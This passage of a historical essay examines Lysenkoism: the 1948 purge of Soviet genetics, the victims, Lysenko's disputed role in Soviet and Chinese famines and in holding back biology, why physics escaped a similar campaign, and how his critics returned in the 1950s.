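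Three days later, the Presidium of the USSR Academy of Sciences issued a twelve-point decree, *Michurinist Biology* (1948). The Presidium dismissed the physiologist Leon Orbeli as head of the Academy's biology division and Schmalhausen as director of an institute. It closed three laboratories, including Nikolai Dubinin's, which studied chromosomes. It also ordered changes to research plans, the training of graduate students and the publishing programme. Supporters of genetics had to leave the councils of the biological institutes and the editorial boards of biological journals.

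To correct a mistaken theory, a scientist needs somewhere to do experiments, a journal that will publish the results and, usually, students who will carry on the work. The decree took all of these away from geneticists, so even one who kept his salary might have had no way to show that Lysenko was wrong.

Institutions, as well as individuals, now had to recant. In a resolution of the same date, *Party Control of Science-Genetics* (1948), the Presidium of the Academy of Sciences of the USSR admitted that it had managed its biological institutes badly and had supported "formal-genetic pseudo-science" in them.

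Meanwhile, the authorities withdrew and destroyed several biology textbooks, including Schmalhausen's book on Darwinism. They also destroyed genetic preparations and strains of mutant organisms, among them laboratory stocks of fruit flies, which geneticists used because a new generation takes only about two weeks. A mutant strain can take years to build up, and it survives only as long as someone keeps breeding it. Losing the stocks therefore made the research harder to resume, even for someone who later got permission, because a laboratory that had lost its only line of flies had to get them from abroad or start again.

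### How many people lost their posts or their lives

Accounts of Lysenkoism give very different numbers of victims, mainly because they count different things.

| Number | What it counts | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 of 52 | VASKhNIL academicians whom the authorities shot | 1936–1938 |
| At least 48 | Staff of Vavilov's institute who died by shooting or in prison, spent years in prison or exile, or lost their jobs | Up to 1941 |
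| 127 | Teachers who lost their jobs, including 66 professors | Autumn 1948 |
| Several thousand | People who lost their jobs, were demoted or lost leadership positions | After August 1948 |
| More than 3,000 | Biologists who lost their jobs or went to prison, according to many popular accounts | The whole campaign |

Vladimir Strunnikov, who headed an Academy of Sciences commission on the history of Soviet genetics, gave two compatible figures. The first, 127, covers only teachers who lost their jobs in a single autumn. The second, "several thousands", also covers demotions and has no clear end date. The larger figure is probably a better guide to how far the campaign reached, but it is vaguer and includes people who stayed in science in a lower position.

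The figure of 3,000 includes both people who were dismissed and people who were imprisoned, and is easily mistaken for a count of deaths or of geneticists. By one estimate, about 300 geneticists faced administrative penalties after the 1948 session, which suggests that most of the 3,000 worked in other parts of biology. The state relied mainly on dismissal in 1948, whereas in the late 1930s it had shot many of its victims.

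These counts omit some deaths. In Omsk, Konstantin Murashinskii, a fungi specialist, refused to accept the results of the session. His accusers charged him with fascism, and he killed himself. Sabinin, one of the four critics of November 1947, also killed himself, as did Aleksandr Promptov, a founder of the Soviet study of animal behaviour.

The earlier killings also help explain why dismissals were enough to silence so many people in 1948. A biologist who had seen what happened to Vavilov's institute could not be sure that losing his job would be the only punishment. Iurii Polianskii, a war veteran who lost his post at Leningrad State University, recalled in 1987 that he and his colleagues had feared incriminating their friends under torture, but had not been afraid for themselves.

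### What scientists said in public

Some scientists carried on with genetics under another name. Pavel Luk'ianenko, a former student of Vavilov, had used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease. At the August session he said his work was based on Michurinist biology. Eichfeld also claimed to be using Lysenko's methods, although he understood what genetics had contributed to breeding. Borinskaya and colleagues write that Luk'ianenko's speech revealed that leading breeders still relied on Vavilov's work while pretending to follow Lysenko.

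This pretence probably did some good, since it let breeders continue with methods that worked, but it also let Lysenko take credit for their results. The record of the session listed a successful wheat variety in support of Michurinist biology, when it was evidence for genetics. An official trying to find out whether Lysenko's methods worked was now getting misleading evidence from the best Soviet breeders.

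The physicist Sergei Vavilov, Nikolai's brother and the president of the Academy of Sciences, faced an even more painful choice. At the Presidium's meeting in late August 1948, he declared Lysenko's ideas scientifically correct and promised to eliminate "reactionary-idealistic biology". In his diary he wrote, "Everything is so sad and shameful." In return, the authorities let him carry out the purge of the Academy himself, and the Academy lost fewer staff than the universities did. His statement may therefore have saved some careers, but anyone who knew only the statement would have taken him for a supporter of Lysenko.

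Others refused such a compromise. Sergei Chetverikov, who headed the genetics department at the university in Gorki, resigned because he could not give up genetics. He added that if he renounced it, no other geneticist would believe him. His remark suggests that geneticists could often tell when a colleague was pretending, because they had known one another for years. A minister, a farm manager or a first-year student could judge only by the public statement.

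In some places, compliance was close to a formality. Blazyte Bauziene (2010), in *Lysenkizmas ir Lietuva*, reports that people who worked in Lithuanian science at the time remembered the campaign as fairly mild. Their memoirs describe leaders of the Lithuanian academy criticising colleagues for form's sake, universities adding Michurinist biology to their courses, and some researchers and students adjusting their topics. This is some evidence that local officials could soften orders from Moscow. However, Blazyte Bauziene notes that Lithuania was also going through mass arrests, deportations and forced collectivization, next to which a change of thesis topic might well have seemed minor.

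Before August 1948, a biologist who praised Lysenko was at least choosing his view over one that others still defended openly. Afterward, a biologist might praise him because they believed him, wanted a dismissed colleague's job, or were trying to protect a laboratory. The number of scientists who publicly agreed with Lysenko therefore stopped being useful evidence of what scientists thought, and it was even less useful as evidence about heredity.

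Some criticism still reached the country's leaders in private. *From Partiinost' to Nauchnost' and Not Quite Back Again* (Pollock, 2017) points to harsh criticism of Lysenko inside the Central Committee in Stalin's last years. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, Stalin received reports of Lysenko's failures and allegedly said that Lysenko should be "forced to love criticism". In 1951 the party expelled Prezent, who lost all his posts.

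The next year, with Stalin's permission, the botany journal *Botanicheskii zhurnal* published an article by Nikolai Turbin criticising Lysenko's views on how species form. Turbin had himself gained from the 1948 purge, when he took over the post of Mikhail Lobashev, a geneticist whom Leningrad University had dismissed.

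## The damage to harvests and to Soviet biology

Popular accounts often blame Lysenko for millions of deaths. The online magazine European Scientist called his ideology "the cause of many famines". It quoted the writer Sam Kean, who speculated in *The Atlantic* that Lysenko "probably killed more human beings than any individual scientist in history". Kean added that nobody could say for sure.

Two famines killed millions of people in the Soviet Union during Lysenko's career. The first, in 1932–1933, killed about 6 million. The second followed the Second World War and killed about 2 million according to Borinskaya and colleagues, or at least 1 million according to Josephson, in *The Stalin Plan for the Transformation of Nature*. Both ended before Lysenko's biology became official doctrine in August 1948, and no famine on that scale occurred in the next 16 years. His methods could still have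 made either famine worse if farms had lost a lot of grain by using them, because the government had ordered farms to vernalize seed in 1931 and Lysenko had run VASKhNIL since 1938.

### The famine of 1932–1933

Historians still disagree about what caused this famine. Some argue that Stalin starved Ukraine on purpose to suppress its nationalism, and others that he wanted to break peasant resistance to collective farms. Robert Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft blame the small harvests on drought and on shortages of labour, capital and draught animals. D'Ann Penner, who studied the North Caucasus, blames a strike by peasants against the government. Tauger (2001) argues in *Natural Disaster and Human Actions in the Soviet Famine of 1931-1933* that natural disasters deserve much more weight than other historians have given them.

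Tauger concludes that the 1932 harvest was much smaller than the official figure of nearly 70 million tonnes. The official figure for 1931 was about the same, but less grain left the villages after the 1932 harvest. Subtracting what the state sent back as seed, food and fodder, the total was 13.7 million tonnes, compared with 18.8 million the year before. If the official harvest figures were right, the villages would have had more food in the spring of 1933 than a year earlier, yet the famine was at its worst that spring. Reports by the farms themselves, which Tauger found in the archives, point to a 1932 harvest of 50 to 55 million tonnes at most.

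Drought had already ruined much of the 1931 crop. In Western Siberia, 38 of 124 districts lost their entire harvest. In 1932 some regions were dry again, but others were far too wet. Around Kiev, twice the usual rain fell between April and mid-June. The damp helped spread rust, a fungus that stops grain from filling out while the ears still look healthy. Tauger thinks this explains why some survivors remembered a good harvest. In 1933 an agronomist estimated that rust and smut, another fungal disease, had destroyed about 9 million tonnes of grain. The estimate was provisional, but it was the only figure Tauger found with any scientific basis for the grain lost to a single cause in 1932.

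The government still bears responsibility for the famine, despite the weather. Officials seized grain from villages that had too little, and the country exported 4.7 million tonnes in the year to June 1932, when people in several regions were already starving. Collectivization had also deprived the farms of many of their horses and some of their most capable farmers. Tauger himself attributes the famine to both human and natural causes.

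Tauger does not include Lysenko's techniques among the rival explanations he reviews, and their effect was probably too small to belong there. If farms had sown a million hectares with vernalized wheat in 1932, which is probably far more than they managed so early in the programme, that would have been 1% of all the land under crops. If every one of those fields had failed, the country would have lost 560,000 tonnes, based on that year's average collective-farm yield of 560 kg per hectare.

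Vernalization also made covered smut more likely, so it could have done some harm by spreading disease. The 1933 estimate of spring wheat lost to smut is about 577,000 tonnes, but most farms had sown ordinary seed, so vernalization can have caused only a fraction of this loss.

| Grain | Million tonnes |
| --- | --- |
| Harvest of 1932, from farm reports in the archives | 50–55 |
| Loss to rust and smut in 1932 | about 9 |
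| Exports, July 1931 to June 1932 | 4.7 |
| Exports, July 1932 to June 1933 | 1.6 |
| All the spring wheat lost to smut in 1932 | 0.58 |
| Total failure of a million hectares of vernalized wheat (hypothetical) | 0.56 |

Even these exaggerated losses each come to only about 1% of the harvest. The famine increased official support for Lysenko, and that effect was larger than his own part in causing the famine.

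Tauger calls resistant varieties of wheat the most important defence against rust, and the geneticists' methods were the ones that produced them. One could argue that the government should therefore have funded this breeding, but breeders could not have had a new wheat ready by the summer of 1932 even if the state had ignored Lysenko completely in 1931.

### The famine after the war

Josephson attributes the postwar famine to the 1946 drought in Ukraine, the North Caucasus, the Volga, Western Siberia and Kazakhstan, and to Stalin's continued investment in industry at the expense of farming. The war had also destroyed farm machinery, killed millions of working-age men and put much of the best land under German occupation. Deaths from the famine peaked in August 1947.

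The case against Lysenko is somewhat stronger for this famine than for the one in 1932, because he had headed the country's agricultural academy for eight years when the drought came. Under a different president, the academy might have given farms hardier varieties. But the country was at war for half of those years, and any variety released in 1940 would have had to survive the occupation before farms could multiply the seed. Lysenko probably contributed somewhat to the famine, but there is no good reason to rank his role with the drought, the war or the government's investment policy.

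### Wasted seed and dead trees

Lysenko's schemes wasted grain and labour. Farms rapidly increased the area under vernalized seed during the 1930s. Where they doubled the seeding rate, the extra seed exceeded the small gain in yield that Konstantinov had measured, for a net loss of roughly 96,000 tonnes of grain per million hectares, before counting the labour. According to Soviet farm advice translated by the CIA, wild oats also crowded out the wheat grown from vernalized seed on some collective farms in Kuybyshev province, on the Volga.

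The 96,000 tonnes lost would have fed several hundred thousand people for a year, so the waste was serious. But the programme grew large only after the worst of the first famine had passed.

The largest scheme of Lysenko's monopoly was to plant trees. On 20 October 1948, less than three months after the VASKhNIL session, the government adopted the Stalin Plan for the Transformation of Nature, a belated response to the drought of 1946. The plan's two main proposals were to send water from northern rivers to the dry south and to plant shelterbelts, which are long strips of trees that protect fields from the wind (EBSCO, *Soviets Adopt Stalin's Plan for the Transformation of Nature*). High costs and engineering problems prevented the water transfer, but the planting went ahead.

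According to Josephson, the planned shelterbelts were 70,000 km long in total. The biggest were eight state protection zones, totalling more than 5,300 km. The FAO, the United Nations food agency, described each zone as one to six parallel belts of trees, 30 to 60 metres wide and about 300 metres apart, running across the path of the dry winds from the east and south-east. The idea was reasonable, because trees slow the wind and trap snow, which leaves more water in the soil.

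Foresters normally spaced young oaks in rows and kept the ground around them clear. Lysenko told farms to sow acorns in dense clusters of about 30 instead. He believed that plants of the same species do not compete, so he expected the seedlings to hold back the weeds together and the surplus ones to die off for the good of the rest. If he was wrong, the seedlings would compete for water in a region where it was already scarce.

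Early reports were enthusiastic. The CIA's *Most Kolkhozes Successfully Initiate the Stalin Plan for the Transformation of Nature*, a translation of a Soviet account, reports that collective farms had planted about 440 million trees and shrubs and 582 tonnes of acorns, with a high survival rate on 64,800 hectares in 13 provinces. But the counts seem to come from soon after planting, before the seedlings had been through a dry summer and a hard winter. The farms that supplied them also had the same reason to report success as those that had filled in Lysenko's questionnaires in the 1930s.

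By 1951 nearly half of the trees planted in 1949 appear to have died. About 10% of all the trees in the programme survived, according to a later estimate. That estimate is rough because the authorities stopped releasing statistics after 1958 and many of the belts went untended.

Lysenko's method cannot account for all of these deaths. Many farms watered the trees too little or received poor planting stock, and the peasants also had crops to look after. Trees in ordinary rows would also have died under these conditions. Measuring the damage from clusters would require comparing them with rows on the same sites, which a survival rate for the whole programme doesn't do. The 90% loss is therefore an upper limit on the harm from cluster planting, and the true share may be a good deal lower.

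The government abandoned the plan after Stalin's death in 1953. Josephson attributes this to the plan's cost, to a better understanding of what Soviet engineers could do and, probably, to the loss of Stalin's personal will. The plan took a great deal of labour, but it did not lead to a famine.

### Hybrid maize and rich milk

Lysenko probably did more damage to Soviet harvests by delaying methods that worked than by promoting ones that failed. Hybrid maize is the clearest example. To produce it, breeders fertilise maize plants with their own pollen for several generations. The inbred plants become uniform but small and weak. Breeders then cross two well-chosen inbred lines, and the offspring are unusually vigorous. In the early decades, these hybrids typically yielded 15–20% more than ordinary maize.

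American farmers began to adopt hybrid maize widely in the mid-1930s, and by the late 1950s nearly all the maize they grew was hybrid. Vavilov and other Soviet geneticists wanted Soviet farms to adopt it too. Lysenko objected that the inbreeding used to produce the parent plants was harmful. It does harm those plants, but not the hybrids produced by crossing them. He preferred crosses between ordinary varieties, which are simpler to make but usually increase yields less. Soviet farms turned to hybrids on a large scale only in the second half of the 1950s, after Khrushchev had begun to promote maize and the government had bought seed from Roswell Garst, an Iowa farmer.

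The delay in introducing hybrid maize may have deprived the Soviet Union of 6 to 8 million tonnes of grain over a decade, slightly less than the 1933 estimate of what rust and smut had destroyed in a single season. Before Khrushchev's campaign, the country grew maize on roughly 4 million hectares. If ordinary maize yielded a tonne per hectare, hybrids would have added 600,000 to 800,000 tonnes a year. This crude estimate is probably too high, because the war would have delayed hybrids anyway and seed farms would have needed years to supply the whole country.

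Khrushchev later expanded maize planting to tens of millions of hectares, much of it too cold or too dry for the crop. Better seed could not have made maize succeed on that land. According to Memorial University, though, people came to question Lysenko under Khrushchev because Soviet harvests fell short while Western breeders had made gains with genetics.

Lysenko's last big scheme was for dairy cattle. In the 1950s, at his experimental farm near Moscow, he began to cross larger cows with bulls of the Jersey breed, which is small but gives very rich milk. He expected well-fed mothers to produce big calves that also inherited the Jersey's rich milk. He also claimed that their descendants would keep this trait without further Jersey crosses.

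According to genetics, though, most of the extra milk fat should disappear within a few generations. A calf with one Jersey parent gets half of its genes from that breed. If farmers keep breeding its descendants with the larger cattle, the Jersey share falls to a quarter in the next generation and then to an eighth. Inspectors who went through the farm's records in 1965 found that the average cow was giving much less milk than a decade earlier.

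Other farms had meanwhile bought Lysenko's crossbred bulls. This mistake was harder to undo than a bad sowing, because a farm can buy ordinary wheat seed the next year, but a pedigree herd takes many years to rebuild.

### China, 1958–1961

The best case for holding Lysenko partly responsible for a famine comes from China. The famine of 1959–1961 killed at least 15 million people and perhaps 30 to 40 million. It followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise the country within a few years and move peasants into huge communes.

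In 1958 Mao issued eight rules for farming, at least two of which drew heavily on Soviet agronomy. One, close planting, applied to food crops Lysenko's claim that plants of the same species don't compete with each other. Peasants had to plant rice and wheat at several times the normal density, and the crowded plants often rotted or produced little grain. The other, deep ploughing, came mainly from other Soviet agronomists, including Terentii Maltsev. Chinese officials took it to extremes, and some peasants dug down a metre or more, which used up labour and in places buried the fertile topsoil.

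Borinskaya and colleagues note that China officially rehabilitated genetics in 1956, two years before it adopted close planting. Chinese agronomists therefore had official permission to reject Lysenko's biology. But the party soon began to persecute scientists again, including geneticists. By 1958 Mao himself backed close planting, so an agronomist who criticised it was disagreeing with him as well as with Lysenko.

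China's grain harvest fell from about 200 million tonnes in 1958 to 170 million in 1959 and 144 million in 1960, according to official figures. Bad farming methods were one cause. The authorities also took millions of peasants out of the fields to build dams and smelt steel, and cut the area under grain by about 9% in 1959. Some regions also had bad weather.

A smaller harvest was also not enough to cause deaths on this scale. The 1959 harvest was 15% smaller than the year before, but the state collected more grain because it based its demands on the enormous yields that local officials had falsely reported. Most scholars treat these seizures and the loss of farm labour as the main causes of the famine, and the farming methods as a lesser one. The differences between provinces fit this view. Mao's eight rules applied everywhere, but death rates were many times higher in some provinces than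 in others, largely because some provincial leaders seized grain much more ruthlessly.

Lysenko's theory may have done more harm than the direct loss from close planting. A leader who believed that crowded plants don't compete could accept a report of a tenfold harvest that he would otherwise have had good reason to doubt, and could also conclude that the country needed less land under grain. The theory may therefore have encouraged both the grain seizures and the cut in sown area. I find this plausible, but with a large reservation, because officials had strong reasons to inflate their figures whatever they thought about plants.

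### The loss to biology

The damage to Soviet science is easier to trace to Lysenko, because the orders of August 1948 caused it directly. Soviet universities then taught no genetics for about seven years. Mikhail Navashin began lecturing on it again in Leningrad in 1955. In 1963 his successor there, Mikhail Lobashev, published the first genetics textbook since the ban. In most places genetics returned to the curriculum only after Khrushchev's fall in October 1964.

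A Soviet biology degree normally took five years. At a university that waited until 1964 to teach genetics properly, the 12 year groups that enrolled from 1948 to 1959 could complete the whole degree without a proper course in the subject. Some of these students taught themselves or found an older geneticist willing to help, but others became teachers. Lysenko's followers still ran university departments and agricultural colleges after 1964, so even later students could not count on learning genetics well.

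The ban came just as molecular biology was taking shape. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA, and between 1961 and 1966 biologists deciphered the code by which it specifies proteins. Much of the new field depended on methods that the Soviet authorities had prohibited. In Paris, for example, François Jacob and Jacques Monod collected and crossed mutant bacteria in which the switch for certain genes was broken, and so discovered how bacteria turn genes on and off. A Soviet biologist could not have openly proposed such an experiment in 1950.

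Lysenkoism removed many of the people best placed to contribute to molecular biology, but Soviet researchers still made some progress in the field. In the late 1950s the biochemists Andrei Belozersky and Aleksandr Spirin compared the DNA and RNA of many bacteria and found that most of the RNA did not match the DNA in composition. This helped to show that biologists had misunderstood how cells use genetic information. Biochemists could do such work because it required chemical analysis but no breeding of mutants.

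The campaign also spread to neighbouring fields. Borinskaya and colleagues write that party ideologists picked a "Lysenko" for each discipline. In 1950 the Soviet academies held sessions on physiology, cytology and microbiology that condemned some of the best work in these subjects. Officials promoted Olga Lepeshinskaia, who claimed to have seen cells form from unstructured living matter, and Gevork Bosh'ian, who claimed that viruses could turn into bacteria. Other biologists had to take both claims seriously in public.

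The damage included the loss of a practical idea. In 1940 the Soviet geneticist Aleksandr Serebrovsky proposed controlling insect pests without poison by breeding and releasing insects in which pieces of two chromosomes had swapped places. Such an insect can be healthy, but when it mates with a wild one, many of the offspring die because they inherit too much of one piece and too little of another. Releasing enough of these insects would shrink the pest population.

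Marcondes, Canale and Benelli report in *Lysenko and the Screwworm Fly* (2020) that opponents called Serebrovsky an "enemy of the people" and that his proposal remained little known until 1965, 17 years after his death. In the United States, Edward Knipling independently developed a related method using sterile males. By the 1990s it had cleared North America and much of Central America of the screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat the flesh of living cattle.

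Lysenko is not to blame for all the cattle that the screwworm killed in the meantime. Serebrovsky had published only a proposal, the fly did not live in the Soviet Union, and Knipling had been working on the problem since the 1930s. But Soviet farms had insect pests of their own, and Serebrovsky had a promising idea for controlling them.

The total loss to science is hard to quantify. One could count Soviet genetics papers before and after 1948 and compare the trend with Soviet chemistry or with genetics in other countries. The comparison would have to allow for the war, the arrests of the 1930s and the isolation of Soviet science in the late 1940s. It would also miss breeders who kept using genetics under Lysenko's name, and it would count papers by Lysenko's followers as output.

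At most, this evidence supports the claim that Lysenko contributed to one famine, in China, as one of several causes and probably not a leading one. In the Soviet Union he made poor harvests somewhat poorer and set genetics back by about a generation. Most of the Soviet loss was maize that farms did not grow and experiments that nobody ran. Such losses did not appear in harvest reports, which made it easier for officials to keep supporting him.

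## Why physics was spared and how Lysenko's monopoly ended

Soviet physics may have escaped the fate of genetics because the state needed an atomic bomb, but the evidence for this usual explanation is weaker than its popularity suggests. It is plausible because officials could overlook maize that farms had not grown but could hardly have overlooked a bomb that failed to explode.

Physics was open to the same kind of attack as genetics. Its two major modern theories, relativity and quantum theory, came from abroad, and both seemed to conflict with the official philosophy of materialism, which held that matter exists independently of anyone who observes it. In relativity, measured times and lengths depend on the observer's motion. Quantum theory, which describes atoms and smaller particles, limits how precisely anyone can know both the position and the momentum of a particle. *We can always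 shoot them later* (Baxter, 2009), a review of Pollock's book on Stalin and the sciences, reports that some Soviet physicists attacked this limit as contrary to materialism.

### The physics meeting of March 1949

The dispute was partly about jobs. Kojevnikov (1996), in *President of Stalin's Academy*, traces it to a quarrel between physicists at Moscow University and those at the Academy of Sciences, who had higher status and more resources. In 1944 the university's physics department refused to give Igor Tamm, a leading theorist, the chair he had held before the war. Academicians protested to the government and in 1946 won the posts of dean and chair for their candidates, but lost both within a year. After the August 1948 session on biology, the university physicists saw a chance to retaliate.

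In November 1948 Kaftanov's ministry, which had just purged the biology departments, drafted a request to the party for a conference on the lack of criticism of idealism in physics. Sergei Vavilov signed it and added the Academy's physicists to the list of participants, a shrewd precaution because Lysenko had won partly by holding his session in an academy he controlled. A committee then prepared for the conference over three months, in 41 long sessions. The university side attended at least twice as often as its opponents and spoke at least three times as often.

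The accusations became uglier after 28 January 1949, when *Pravda* intensified a campaign against "cosmopolitans", most of whom were Jewish. The committee's main targets were influential academicians, also mostly Jewish. Yet nobody on the committee called quantum mechanics itself idealist or criticised the people working on the bomb. By mid-March the organisers had reserved a hall, printed invitations, agreed on quotas for 600 participants and approved almost all the speeches.

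In their draft resolution, they accused the physicists Lev Landau and Abram Joffe of grovelling to the West and Pyotr Kapitza of cosmopolitanism. They also asked for new editorial boards at the journals and more research money for the universities. Kojevnikov concludes that the meeting would have changed who held power in Soviet physics without banning any theory. This fits the draft, but the meeting might still have led to something worse, since much of the damage in biology came from orders that ministries and academies issued after the session.

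The meeting was due to open on 21 March but did not. On 2 April Kaftanov proposed 10 May instead. Dmitri Shepilov, who ran the party's propaganda department, passed the matter to the Central Committee's Secretariat with a note that the organisers had prepared the meeting badly and should postpone it, but he suggested no new date. The Secretariat accepted his wording on 9 April, apparently without much discussion. In October an official sent the ministry's papers to the archive with a note that the Secretariat had cancelled the meeting.

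### How good the evidence for the bomb explanation is

Physicists have long told a story that Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the bomb project, stopped the meeting. One version, which Kowalski posted to a mailing list for physics teachers, goes back to Igor Golovin, the deputy director of Kurchatov's institute. In it, Lavrenty Beria, who supervised the project for the party leadership, suggested a purge of relativity and quantum mechanics, and Kurchatov replied that the bomb depended on both. Beria told Stalin, who called off the meeting. In another version, Kurchatov warned Stalin directly. Baxter repeats Stalin's alleged comment on the physicists: "Leave them in peace. We can always shoot them later."

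No known document from 1949 confirms any of this. Baxter notes that the records Pollock studied give no explicit reason for the cancellation, although he thinks the reason is obvious. Kojevnikov rejects the story because the Secretariat made the decision and he found no evidence that Beria or Stalin took part. Kurchatov had not yet tested a bomb, so his position was insecure. Kojevnikov also argues that nobody could have told a Soviet leader, even in private, that correct philosophy would harm correct physics. He suspects a quiet intrigue. Vavilov had signed the earlier proposals for the meeting but did not sign the request for a new date, and he was apparently present on 9 April to report on other business.

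Kojevnikov's point about philosophy is the weakest of these, because Kurchatov did not need to say anything about Marxism and could have said instead that his staff were busy.

Other historians accept the bomb explanation. David Holloway, who wrote a history of the Soviet bomb, argues that Stalin and Beria knew from their spies that Western physics had produced a working weapon. *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* (Vizgin, 1999) presents extensive material to show that physicists used their importance to the bomb to resist ideological pressure in the 1940s and 1950s. Kojevnikov and the historian Gennady Gorelik published a dialogue the same year on what had saved Soviet physics, so the question was still open 50 years after the event.

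Foreign journalists of the period had the same idea. Time magazine wrote that the Soviet authorities had until recently left physicists alone because they needed all of them for the bomb, but were now bringing them into line too. This was a guess from abroad, though it suggests that the protection did not look very dependable.

A reviewer in The New York Review of Books argues instead that physics was spared because it had people of great courage, such as Tamm, Joffe and Yakov Frenkel, and no ambitious charlatan like Lysenko. Courage cannot account for much of the difference, since the geneticists Nikolai Vavilov and Rapoport also had plenty of it. The lack of a Lysenko is a more persuasive explanation, because the university physicists had grievances and slogans but nothing like branching wheat to offer Stalin.

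The evidence supports a modest version of the bomb explanation. Soviet leaders were unlikely to let anyone disrupt the people building their bomb, and the committee seems to have understood this, because it left those people out of its accusations. We don't know whether the Secretariat dropped the meeting for this reason. The bomb also protected physicists better than it protected their theories. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, followed an American design that spies had obtained, and a ban on teaching relativity to undergraduates would not have delayed it.

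### Physiology, chemistry, computing and linguistics

If the need for quick, visible results protected physics, sciences without such results should have fared worse, and physiology did. In October 1949 Stalin wrote to Yuri Zhdanov about the followers of Ivan Pavlov, the physiologist famous for training dogs to salivate at a signal. Stalin advised him to gather Pavlov's supporters quietly, assign them roles and only then call a meeting. At the joint session of two academies that opened on 28 June 1950, speakers accused Leon Orbeli and other former pupils of Pavlov of straying from his teaching. The accused apologised, and several lost their posts.

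Pavlov, unlike Lysenko, was a great scientist, and his experiments were sound. But his self-appointed heirs turned his work into a doctrine that physiologists had to follow, and in October 1951 they extended it to psychiatry. A wrong theory of mental illness can last a long time in a hospital, because patients recover or fail to recover for many reasons. The theory's failure would also have done Stalin very little harm.

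The campaign in chemistry was milder. Critics attacked resonance theory, in which chemists describe a molecule such as benzene as a blend of several structures, none of which exists by itself. One critic, Chelintsev, wanted to replace it with his own theory, but the party never gave him Lysenko's powers. Pechenkin finds that the campaigns in physics and chemistry destroyed little research, but they encouraged conformism and narrowed what scientists studied. The state needed chemists for industry and weapons, but it probably risked little by condemning resonance theory, because factories could keep making the same products.

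Officials made a similar distinction in computing. In the early 1950s the Soviet press denounced cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as a pseudoscience. At the same time, Soviet engineers were building computers for military calculations. The army needed those computers to give correct answers, and hostile newspaper articles about cybernetics were not a problem for it. The press attacks stopped in the mid-1950s.

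Linguistics does not fit this pattern. The dominant doctrine came from Nikolai Marr, who had held that language belongs to a social class and changes with the economic system. His opponents used the older comparative method, in which linguists work out how languages are related by finding regular correspondences between their words. In June 1950, after a debate in *Pravda*, Stalin published an article against Marr's followers, even though their revolutionary, anti-Western theory had made them seem likely to win any Soviet campaign.

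No harvest or weapon depended on linguistics, so Stalin could have kept Marr's doctrine for decades without suffering for it. The better theory won because he adopted it, and linguists then had to agree with him instead of Marr. A patron can evidently drop an official doctrine even if it has not caused a serious failure. Stalin wrote that science could not develop without "the conflict of opinions and the freedom of criticism", but he did not extend this freedom to linguists who still agreed with Marr.

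Agriculture is a difficult case for the opposite reason. Crops fail within a year, and Soviet leaders cared a great deal about grain, yet Lysenko's doctrine survived because so many things affect a harvest that he could always blame something else. A failed bomb test would also have prompted excuses, but Beria's specialists had instruments and a strong personal interest in finding the real cause. Quick and serious failure therefore seems to limit an official doctrine only if the patron can also tell what caused it. This would explain why leaders who desperately wanted grain kept a method that did not produce it, but a handful of sciences under one dictator is not enough evidence to establish it.

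### The same biology in other countries

The Soviet Union's allies are a cleaner comparison because they all received the same doctrine. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, almost all socialist countries required the teaching of Michurinist biology, from Soviet textbooks or books by local followers of Lysenko. It lasted much longer in some countries than in others.

| Country | What happened to Michurinist biology |
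| --- | --- |
| East Germany | It won little support among biologists or officials |
| Hungary | Scientists began criticising it and undoing its effects in 1953 |
| Poland | The authorities imposed it, but articles promoting it disappeared from the mass media after 1956 |
| China | The authorities persecuted geneticists, then officially rehabilitated genetics in 1956 |
| Czechoslovakia | Most biologists took a negative view of it by the late 1950s |
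| Romania | It survived until the mid-1960s |

These dates fit political events much better than differences in the scientific evidence, since a Romanian biologist could learn about the structure of DNA as easily as a Hungarian one. Hungary got a reforming prime minister a few months after Stalin's death. Poland's communist leadership changed in 1956, the year Khrushchev denounced Stalin and Mao invited Chinese intellectuals to speak more freely.

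East Germany is the most instructive case, because Hans Stubbe ran the kind of test there that had become dangerous in Moscow. Stubbe, who directed a plant research institute at Gatersleben, repeated the Lysenkoist grafting experiments with tomatoes in the early 1950s and found no sign that a graft changed the plant's heredity. He published the result and kept his post. East German leaders may have been unwilling to impose Lysenko's views because until 1961 a biologist who lost his job could leave for the West through Berlin.

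In Czechoslovakia, Vladimir Novák kept trying to reconcile Lysenko's ideas with modern evolutionary theory for the rest of his life. Without the state's power behind him, he did little harm to genetics, and Schneider's work with salamanders in East Germany did little harm either.

China's reversal in 1956 was fragile because the party kept the power to silence the geneticists it had allowed to speak. Two years later, Mao imposed close planting without having to restore the ban on genetics.

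### Lysenko's critics return, 1952–1961

In the Soviet Union, some open criticism of Lysenko returned while Stalin was still alive. In 1952, *Botanicheskii zhurnal* published N. D. Ivanov's attack on Lysenko's theory of species in the same issue as Turbin's article. The botanist Vladimir Sukachev complained to the Central Committee about faults in both Lysenko's theories and his practical work. Early in 1953, the journal printed an article by Sukachev on relations within and between species. Lysenko had based his practice of planting acorns in clusters on a claim about these relations. Pollock connects the criticism with a wider shift in party ideology towards scientific truthfulness, which Stalin's articles on linguistics had encouraged.

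Lysenko might have fallen if Stalin had not died in March 1953. Lysenko then won over Khrushchev with new promises of larger harvests.

The penalties for criticising him were nevertheless becoming lighter. The party's journal *Kommunist* called for free discussion in science, and the Central Committee allowed several biological journals to debate Lysenko's views on species. Researchers sent many letters against him, as did farm workers who had seen his methods fail. Leningrad University took back biologists it had lost after 1948.

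Three biologists, Vladimir Aleksandrov, Dmitri Lebedev and Yuri Olenov, then organised the protest known as the Letter of Three Hundred. Private complaints had achieved little, so they wrote a 21-page memorandum on the state of Soviet biology, collected signatures for it and sent it to the party leadership on 11 October 1955. Supporters from other sciences included Landau, Tamm and Vitaly Ginzburg, who all later won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and Yuli Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich, two leading bomb designers.

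Khrushchev reportedly called the letter "outrageous". Vsevolod Stoletov, who had taken Nemchinov's post in 1948 and was now a deputy minister, suggested a broad scientific discussion. He expected Lysenko's side to win, but the discussion brought the letter more support, and in 1956 Lysenko resigned as president of VASKhNIL.

The physicists offered geneticists laboratories as well as signatures. In 1956 and 1957 the Academy of Sciences set up genetics laboratories inside its physics institutes, where Lysenko's allies had little control. Physicists could officially justify their interest in heredity because radiation causes mutations and the nuclear programme exposed people to it. Sos Alichanian, who had defended genetics at the August session, later worked on the genetics of microbes at Kurchatov's institute. The Academy also founded an Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk, far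 from Moscow.

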